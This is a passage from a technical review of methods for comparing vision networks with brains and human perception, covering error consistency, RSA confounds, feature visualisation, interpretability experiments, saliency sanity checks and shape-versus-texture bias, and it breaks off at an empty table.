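Error consistency needs no access to the brain. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to find out whether two observers, human or artificial, fail on the same images. Accuracy cannot settle this, since two observers who are each right 90% of the time may make entirely different mistakes. Counting how often they agree is not enough either, because two accurate observers agree on most images simply by both being right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the images:

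expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters, measures how far the observed agreement exceeds the expected one, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two observers with 90% accuracy, the agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 85% of the images, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. On 200 images, this means each observer made 20 mistakes and they shared five, where chance would give two. Two unrelated observers would share five or more about 3% of the time, so 200 images are barely enough to distinguish such a small kappa from zero.

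Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen convolutional networks. Both groups got about 96% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, which left few mistakes to compare, so the main tests used silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories.

People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which images were difficult. The networks agreed with one another even more, although they were less accurate (54% correct on silhouettes, compared with 75% for people). But agreement between networks and people was close to chance (kappa near zero) for edge drawings and cue-conflict images. This was also true of CORnet-S, a recurrent network reputed to be the best current model of the ventral stream, which behaved much like ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network without recurrent connections.

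A kappa near zero between people and networks is strong evidence that they process images differently. Because people agree with one another, their mistakes must have shared causes, and those causes evidently do not affect the networks in the same way. A high kappa would be weaker evidence that people and networks process images alike, because two observers can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Both might fail on blurred pictures, one because it needs fine texture and the other because it needs sharp outlines. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that always produce the same sorted list by different steps.

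In 2021 Geirhos and others extended the comparison to more kinds of distorted pictures and to networks trained on far larger collections. Training on the larger collections often made the networks' mistakes more like people's, but a substantial gap remained.

### Different networks with equal scores

If scores measured how brain-like a network is, very different networks should get different scores. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) tested nine convolutional networks in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million weights. The human data came from brain scans of 24 people who looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places, so each list for RSA has 1,891 pairs of pictures.

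They first compared each layer without reweighting its features, and every layer of every network fell short of the noise ceiling. Then they reweighted the features. For each layer, they found the 100 directions in which its activations varied most, calculated a separate set of dissimilarities for each direction, and fitted the weighted combination that best matched the human data. They tested the fit on people and pictures they had not used to make it. Reweighting more than doubled the share of the explainable variance that the networks accounted for, and five of the nine networks now had at least one layer that was statistically indistinguishable from the noise ceiling. A network with a low RSA score may therefore have the relevant features but in the wrong proportions.

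After training and reweighting, all nine networks predicted the brain about equally well, and deeper networks had no advantage. Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' shared design, many layers of filters that each process a small region, matters more for this prediction than their differences do.

The test may also have been unable to detect differences that matter. The noise ceiling in this study is a correlation of only about 0.4 with one person's data, so a perfect model of human IT would have scored no higher, and 62 objects on a plain grey background leave little room for networks to differ. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) examines more generally whether such scores can separate more brain-like models from less brain-like ones. By its standard, a model passes if it resembles a brain as closely as another brain does.

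### Larger and more accurate networks

For some years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted neurons better, which suggested that progress in computer vision would produce better models of the brain without further effort. Gokce and Schrimpf tested this by training more than 600 networks themselves, systematically varying the design, the number of weights and the number of training images. They then fitted curves to the scores, with C standing for the amount of computation used in training:

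brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

The brain score levels off at 0.48, and each 76-fold increase in computation halves its distance from that limit. The behaviour score, which compares how networks and primates confuse objects with one another, does not level off below 1, but halving its distance from a perfect score would take about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Adding training images helped more than adding weights for a fixed amount of computation.

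Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) are more pessimistic in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. In Brain-Score's results for IT, they found that networks' scores rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Scores declined among more accurate networks. They found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from a public library on another set of IT recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted these recordings no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network.

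The researchers suspected that accurate networks had begun to use features that people ignore. In an online game, people had marked the parts of ImageNet photographs they considered important for recognising the object. The researchers made heatmaps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision and correlated them with the maps people had made. A version of ResNet-50 matched people best after adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. However, these results are uncertain because Wichmann and Geirhos judge that heatmap methods do not yet explain well enough what networks have learned.

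A training experiment supports the explanation better than the maps do. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to classify objects and penalised them when the pixels they relied on differed from the parts people had marked. These networks predicted IT better. The pixels a network relies on therefore appear to affect how well it predicts neurons, and the decline in scores is not inevitable with deep networks.

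It is less clear whether scores decline or only level off. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf compared networks on eight datasets, including electrode recordings from monkeys and several kinds of human brain measurement. On average, more accurate networks scored higher, but the gains shrank as accuracy rose. Networks from the library that Linsley and colleagues used followed the same curve. An average over many brain areas could hide a decline in IT, so the two findings may be compatible. In either case, making a network more accurate no longer reliably gives it a much better brain score.

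Gokce and colleagues also trained networks directly on brain recordings, alternating this with ordinary ImageNet training. For one small transformer, this raised the average score from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. Replacing the usual regression with a more flexible method that pooled data across subjects raised the average from 0.516 to 0.527, without any change to the networks. So a difference of 0.01 between two published scores may come from the method researchers use to relate a network to brain recordings. Gokce and colleagues write that better prediction does not establish that a network and the brain share a mechanism.

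### Planted patches

RSA scores can be high even when two systems respond to different properties, if those properties produce the same pattern of similarities. Light bulbs and balloons are both shiny and round, while dogs are neither. A system that responds only to shininess and one that responds only to shape will therefore both represent bulbs as more similar to balloons than to dogs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a second-order confound in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, and they built networks to find out how much it can raise a score.

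The experimenters took 3,200 images that other researchers had shown to monkeys, in eight categories such as faces, boats and fruits. They added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to each image, in a position that depended on the category. A computer search chose the eight positions so that the patches were close together for categories that produced similar activity in the monkeys' IT and far apart for the others. They then trained networks from random weights to classify the images. The networks learned to use only the patch, and without it their accuracy fell to about chance.

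Despite this, their RSA scores with monkey IT matched those of an ordinary network trained on ImageNet and the unmodified images. Scores were much lower for comparison networks, where the patches were equally informative about the category but their positions were unrelated to the similarities in IT or reversed them. The high scores therefore came from the arrangement of the patches.

Dujmović and colleagues ran another simulation with data from human IT to address the objection that no natural confound would be arranged so conveniently. This time they placed single pixels by hand, without consulting the brain data, following the obvious hierarchy of the categories, with animate things apart from inanimate ones and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting networks again matched human IT as well as an ordinary network did, whereas networks trained with randomly placed pixels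 did not. Many properties of natural images could follow such a hierarchy. Cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other in colour and texture as well as in shape, and differ from aeroplanes in all three.

The simulations are also limited because the networks saw images with patches, while the monkeys had seen the originals. The networks scored low on the originals, so a benchmark that used identical images for both would have revealed that they relied on the patches. It would not reveal that a network relied on a natural confound, because the monkeys' images would contain the confound too. The simulations show that a matching RSA score is possible without any shared method of recognising objects, but Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that this may not explain the scores of ordinary networks.

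In their simulations, one network's score also changed greatly with the test images. They cite Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), who similarly found that the agreement between networks and real brains depends on which pictures researchers use. What the viewer is doing may matter too. Most benchmarks use recordings from subjects who only look at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two monkeys that saw the same 1,320 images while only watching and while choosing between objects. The networks matched IT less well when the monkeys were choosing.

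### Objects on the wrong background

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, looked for a confound in Brain-Score's own data. The IT recordings they used came from monkeys viewing images of objects on random backgrounds. Some of these images show the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds, which let Malhotra and Bowers run a controlled experiment without recording from more monkeys.

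They fitted the usual regression and then tested it on 168 pairs of images. In the control condition, the network was given the same image as the monkey. In the swap condition, it was given the same object in the same pose on another background. A network that predicted IT from the object alone would do equally well in both conditions. For the four networks tested, the share of variance explained fell by more than half when the backgrounds differed.

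Brain-Score presents its IT score as a measure of core object recognition, the ability to recognise an object quickly despite changes in its position, lighting or surroundings. The result undermines this interpretation, since much of the score did not depend on the object. Malhotra and Bowers add that the rest could have other confounds, because the two images in a pair also shared the object's texture.

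But the networks were probably predicting a real response to backgrounds in IT, although this isn't what the benchmark is described as measuring. If the neurons had responded only to the object, swapping one random background for another would have made no difference on average. The drop implies that the monkeys' neurons responded to the backgrounds too, and that the networks captured some of this response.

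A study of people supports the same conclusion. *Human Visual Cortex and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Care Deeply about Object Background* (2023) compared four networks with EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. The experimenters placed identical objects on different artificial backgrounds to separate the effect of the background from the effect of the object's category. The published version reports that brain activity in the first tenth of a second, like the early layers of the networks, represented the background rather than the category. The networks' success in predicting EEG depended mainly on how the networks and the brain processed backgrounds.

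### Predicting the visual cortex from captions

A model can even predict activity in visual cortex without receiving an image. Doerig and colleagues (2025) gave a language model captions that people had written for photographs. The model's numerical representations of the captions predicted activity in high-level visual areas of people who had looked at the photographs.

The language model received no pixels, so its success cannot come from detecting edges, separating an object from its background or any other step of vision. A caption and a high-level visual area presumably both reflect what the scene contains, such as a child feeding a horse. This gives researchers a reason to look beyond object categories when studying what these areas represent. It also shows that a model can score highly in these areas without doing any visual processing.

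Regression scores may also reflect how many independent directions a network's activations vary in. Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks with more of these directions tend to predict visual cortex better. Such networks give the regression more features to draw on. Brains may share this property, but a researcher who compares two networks should check whether the higher-scoring one captures a particular feature of vision or only has a greater variety of features.

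### How defenders interpret the scores

Some defenders think the pattern of similarities matters in itself. According to Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, as discussed by Dujmović and colleagues, this pattern determines what later brain areas can read out, regardless of which neurons carry the information. Some philosophers go further and hold that a representation is nothing more than a set of similarity relations, so two systems with the same pattern have the same representation by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even on this view, two systems that match on one set of pictures may not match on another, and that vision scientists usually want to know whether a system uses shape or surface.

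In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić (2024) likewise argues that RSA does not determine the mechanism, partly because researchers can choose among several measures of similarity. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that a small, unrepresentative group of units or neurons can produce the agreement that standard measures detect. Those measures therefore cannot distinguish networks with the same circuits from networks whose combined outputs merely look alike.

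A network that accurately predicts how a neuron will respond to new pictures can be useful even if it works differently from the brain, as long as those pictures resemble the ones in the test. Linsley and colleagues mention its use in developing devices and in experiments on simulated neurons. Wichmann and Geirhos draw a similar distinction between statistical models, which need only predict the data, and mechanistic models, whose parts should correspond to causes. They regard current networks as statistical models at best. They also warn that ranking models on a single scale discourages new approaches, which usually score worse at first.

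### Adding experiments to the benchmark

Brain-Score has begun to include controlled experiments. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) report in *MindSet* that the benchmark now contains several tests with images from psychological experiments, including three of the thirty experiments in their toolbox. Brain-Score's competition for tests that make models fail also encourages controlled experiments.

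These additions will help more if the benchmark reports the effect of each manipulation, as Bowers and colleagues ask, instead of averaging over the conditions. For example, the background experiment could give two results for each network, one for matching backgrounds and one for swapped backgrounds. The difference between them would show how much of the network's score came from the background, and it would be small for a network that recognises objects as independently of their surroundings as Brain-Score's definition requires.

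## Describing features from the images that activate them

To find out which properties of a picture a network responds to, many researchers look at the images that strongly activate single units. In a convolutional network, they usually treat the whole map that a filter produces as one unit and average its activations over all positions.

### Photographs, synthetic images and labelled concepts

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate a unit most. If the top nine all show dogs, the unit may respond to dogs. But dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so the photographs don't show whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to an eye.

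Feature visualisation is an attempt to separate such properties by making an image from scratch. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activation. It searches for the image x* that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) penalizes unnatural-looking images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the resulting image tends to look like noise. The best-known version of the method comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), which presents it as a way to see what a network, or part of one, responds to. If the finished image contains eyes but no faces, an eye is probably enough to activate the unit. However, the penalty also shapes the image, so part of what a viewer sees reflects the researchers' choices.

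*Network Dissection* (2017) replaces the viewer's judgement with a measure of overlap. The method uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled colours, textures, objects and other concepts pixel by pixel. For each unit, it marks the positions with the highest 0.5% of activations across the whole collection. It then compares the marked area M with the area C that people labelled with a concept, using a score called intersection over union:

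IoU = (area in both M and C) / (area in M, C or both)

The score is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Researchers call the unit a detector for the concept if the score exceeds 0.04, a cut-off that *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) also uses. Suppose a unit's marked area is 1,000 pixels, grass covers 3,000 pixels, and they overlap in 200 pixels. The score is 200/3,800, or about 0.05, so the unit counts as a grass detector even though four-fifths of its strongest responses lie outside the grass.

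The cut-off has to be low because the marked area is small. A concept that covers 10% of all pixels cannot score above 0.05, even if every marked position lies on it. The method also gives a low score to a unit that responds consistently to a concept missing from Broden's list.

### Units with several meanings

Some units respond strongly to things that have nothing obvious in common. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of activations. For example, a layer of two units might represent a cow as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and a piano as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to cows and pianos, so no single description fits it. This works as long as cows and cars rarely appear together, because a picture with both would produce (1, 1), which looks the same as a very strong response to a piano.

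A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a common type called TopK. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

and training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b to reduce the loss

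‖x − x̂‖²

The first matrix turns the activations into a much longer list, with one number per feature. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The second matrix reconstructs the original activations from those k features, and the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the example with two units, an autoencoder that learned three features and could use only one at a time would represent (0.7, 0.7) as piano rather than as part cow and part car.

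That study trained autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers. The researchers then looked at a mix of pictures of autoencoder features and single units, and rated how interpretable each was without knowing which were which. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the features more interpretable than the units in every layer. The researchers also described about 6,600 features by hand. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits the transformer's grid of patches. A deeper one responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. Features in the middle layers were harder to describe, and some seemed to represent things like the narrow space between two objects.

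These ratings show that the features seem understandable, but not that people understand them correctly. The loss does not require a feature to match a human concept or to matter for the network's answer. There is also more than one way to divide a layer into features. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features, even when their features as a group cover much the same range of activations.

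### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Anyone who understands a unit should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with units from Inception V1, a convolutional network. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the example images were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Units that looked especially clear were not significantly easier to predict than randomly chosen ones.

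Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how units respond to natural images. They acknowledge a more serious limitation, that the test images came from the two extremes of each unit's activation range.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, the same group (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) then tested whether people could tell which part of an image causes the activation. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. They were right 60% of the time with no other images to guide them, 67% with synthetic images and about the same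 with photographs. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, scored 63%. Synthetic images helped no more than photographs did, although they are supposed to isolate the cause of a unit's response. However, the squares were large and could cover several features at once, so the test may have missed a finer understanding of what activates a unit.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task of choosing between two photographs to 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. With photographs as a guide, participants scored around 80% for every network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand.

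The researchers also made the task harder for two of the networks. The images that guided participants still came from the top of each unit's range, but the strongly activating test image now came from around the 99th percentile. That is still far above average, though in a collection of 50,000 photographs about 500 would activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it came close to chance. It was lower still at the 95th percentile. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but not how the unit responds to most others. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top, so there was no sign that the strongest images produced a different kind of response.

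Such experiments are expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic measure whose results correlate well with those from human participants. It can cover all the units in a network, but it may reproduce any flaws in the human task.

### A flaw in the task, and six transformers compared

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found such a flaw in that participants can choose correctly by working out what a unit does *not* respond to. If all the weakly activating examples show corn, they can reject the test photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should then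 have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

In the earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. Another reasonable correction is to calculate how much of the remaining gap to 100% the examples closed, because people who answered correctly without useful examples could not improve any further. By that measure the networks are practically equal, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The control shows that ResNet-50's original lead is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

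Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate, and used them to compare six vision transformers. ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are networks trained for general use. CLIP and SigLIP had learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. They trained sparse autoencoders on the final representation of each network. For each of 559 photographs covering a wide range of categories, they tested the three features that mattered most to a simple classifier trained on that representation.

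Participants saw a synthetic image for each feature, along with nine photographs that activated it strongly and heatmaps of where it was active in them. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The researchers call the result localizability. To score a click, they calculated the share p of pixels with a lower value on the new photograph's heatmap than the clicked pixel, and the same share m for the heatmap's average value:

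score = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores close to 1. If the average value is at the 70th percentile, a click on a pixel at the 85th percentile scores 0.75.

In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This measured what the researchers call semanticity, which has two scores. Plausibility, measured with CLIP, is how well the description matches the most active parts of the nine photographs, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

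| Network | Training | Localizability (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

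All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a similarly sized network, on localizability and both measures of semanticity. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that network came last on localizability and agreement. Studies that only ask people whether a feature looks interpretable may therefore mislead.

The networks with the most compact features, those active in a small part of the image, were the easiest to understand. The rank correlation between compactness and localizability was 0.91. The scoring method probably does not explain this, since random clicks would usually score lower on a compact feature than on a diffuse one. The order of the networks also stayed broadly the same when the researchers rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap. But the networks also differ in training data, loss and other respects, so the comparison cannot show that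 compactness makes features understandable. A training experiment that changed only compactness could test this.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs, but six networks are too few to establish this. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlations between ImageNet accuracy and the three measures ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, so more accurate networks could well be somewhat harder to understand. Features were not significantly more understandable in networks that relied on the same parts of an image as people do, but the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

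### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

Saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that most affect a network's answer, can also mislead. In the simplest version, each pixel's value is the gradient, which is how much the score for a category would change if that pixel changed slightly. Several other methods modify the gradient to produce a cleaner map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and made a new map at each stage. The maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM changed substantially. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed. For some other methods,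 a bird was still visible in the map after several layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values was gone.

A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training images, but they could not learn any real connection between an image and its category. Some of the maps made from them still highlighted plausible parts of the object. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar images. A map that traces the outline of a bird is therefore poor evidence that the network recognises birds by their outline.

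Researchers have since questioned the tests too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the randomisation test, but leaves out one common similarity measure because it can stay high even after the weights are randomised. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a map must pass both original tests to count as an explanation, but passing them is not sufficient.

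### A doughnut picture for a feather unit

Feature visualisations had no comparable check until Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network could be altered to produce misleading ones. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that appear during visualisation, from the initial noise onwards. The circuit passes on the activation of a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and of a unit that responds to doughnuts when it is synthetic. Visualising the circuit's output therefore produces a doughnut, although the output does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. Doing this for the whole last layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, the researchers made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly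 identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception V1, because ordinary networks do not contain circuits built to deceive. They made synthetic images for units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category, and compared the activations these images produced with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic image for the cat unit was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza was, and it became more similar only in later layers. The synthetic image therefore activates the cat unit largely through different processing from that of cat photographs. The check covered one visualisation method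 and the last layer of one network, so the result may not apply equally to units in the middle layers.

They also proved that better pictures of the maximum alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose a unit's activations range from 0 to 10, and someone knows which images produce those two extremes. For any other image, the guess with the smallest worst-case error is 5, which may be wrong by as much as 5. Even if we consider only units in neural networks, every unit has another possible unit that shares its two extreme images but responds very differently to the images in between. A viewer cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

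The proof concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and real units may be more predictable. The 82% result in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues shows that synthetic images carry some information about ordinary units. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. They add that other researchers have also manipulated which photographs activate a unit most strongly.

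### Sampling images instead of picking the strongest

More recently, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* to describe a feature by a whole distribution of images instead of the few that activate it most strongly. They argue that synthetic images can differ too much from natural ones, while the selection of top photographs depends too much on the activation threshold the researcher chooses. When strong activations are rare, most of the selected photographs lie just above the threshold, so a small change in it can alter much of the selection.

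They look for the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. If p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) is the feature's activation, the solution is

q(x) = p(x) × exp(βs(x)) / Z

where β controls how strongly the distribution favours high activations and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no cut-off. If β is 0.7, each additional unit of activation roughly doubles an image's relative probability. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with two-dimensional data, setting both to the same average activation. Their distribution stayed closer to the original data and changed less when they adjusted the target. They then applied the method to features of DINOv3, using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, guided by the feature's activation.

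If the generator represents natural images well, the method should give a more representative picture of a feature than nine photographs do. But it does not remove confounds, because the formula changes only how often each level of activation occurs, not the mix of images within each level. If nearly all the natural images that strongly activate a feature show a cow on grass, nearly all the strongly activating generated samples will too.

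### From "activates it" to "detects it"

The images that activate a unit most strongly can all show cows without the unit being a cow detector. A cow detector should respond to most cows and little else, and it should respond because of the cow. Suppose 500 photographs in a collection of 50,000 contain cows, and a unit responds strongly to 50 of these and to no other photographs. Its top nine images all show cows, but it misses 90% of the photographs that contain them. It may respond only to black and white patches, or to cows seen from the side.

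Looking at weaker activations, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, can show that a unit doesn't respond to most cows. Labelled images can show what else it responds to, as long as the labels cover those things. Testing whether the unit responds to the cow or to the grass around it requires altered images, such as the same cow on sand.

Even a unit that meets all three conditions may contribute little to the network's answer. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its importance for the task. However, silencing or altering some interpretable units does change the network's behavior.

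Looking at images can suggest features that no one would have thought to put on a list. For instance, the concepts in Broden do not include an L-shaped corner that has to fit a grid of patches. A researcher who notices such a feature can then shift a picture of a corner a few pixels at a time and measure when the response disappears.

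## Shape against texture, a controlled experiment and its revisions

Images that strongly activate the deeper units of a network often show parts of objects, such as wheels or windows. For several years many researchers took this as evidence that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, as people do. But the networks could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the pictures' large-scale structure, and they did badly on sketches. BagNets compute the evidence for each category from each small patch of an image separately, then add it up. One that used patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of almost any object, still had the right category among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

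Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tried to decide between the two explanations in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). Their experiment became the standard way to compare shape and texture, but researchers have since found several faults in it.

### Cats with elephant skin

The researchers first removed information from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. People and networks both recognised almost all the originals and the greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. But a network trained on photographs has never processed an edge drawing, so it might fail because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the texture is missing.

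Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they contain both shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues made them by style transfer, in which a program changes an image's pixels until a trained network's activations meet two conditions. Their layout has to match the layout for one photograph, such as a picture of a cat. The correlations between them, regardless of position, have to match those for another, such as a close-up of elephant skin.

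The objects came from 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, car, clock and bottle. Each category had ten object photographs and three texture photographs, and the experimenters kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture, 1,280 in total. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these and conflicted in the other 1,200.

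Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right answer. For the networks, the experimenters translated ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the same 16. The result is a single number:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

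People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, which were common for both people and networks.

Two control experiments tested how far the result depended on the procedure. In one, ten other people had to ignore the shape and click on the texture. Many of their answers, perhaps most, still matched the shape, which suggests that people find shape hard to ignore. The other control replaced style transfer with texture photographs cut to the outline of an object. People again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with style transfer.

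### Repainting ImageNet

To test whether the training images had caused the preference, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. An object's surface then no longer predicted its category, but its shape mostly still did. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reached only 10.0% accuracy when trained and tested on these images, so small details were no longer enough to classify them.

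A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the ordinary images. Both networks had the same architecture, so convolution alone does not make a network rely on texture over shape. The experimenters also used different style-transfer methods for training and testing, which makes it less likely that the network had merely adapted to the quirks of one method.

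The retrained network also performed better on most kinds of distortion, although it had never trained on them. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to its use of shape. But repainting also changes the colours and fine detail of every training image, and either change could make a network more robust. The benefit also depended on the test. On a test of 15 common types of image damage, training on repainted images alone left the error score about the same (77.3, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training). Training on both repainted and original images lowered it to 69.3.

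### Cropping, blurring and the training recipe

Training on paintings is an unnatural remedy for texture bias, and it does not explain what in ordinary training produces the bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder for these networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made of small copies of another letter, with either the large or the small letter as the correct answer. The two tasks differ only in scale. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

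The researchers then studied augmentation, which alters training images at random so that a network does not memorise them. The usual method crops a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A crop that small may show a patch of a cat's fur but not its outline. Cropping only from the centre raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in the three other networks tested.

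Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise also raised it. Hermann and colleagues combined these changes one after another:

| Training of ResNet-50, each row adding to the last | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
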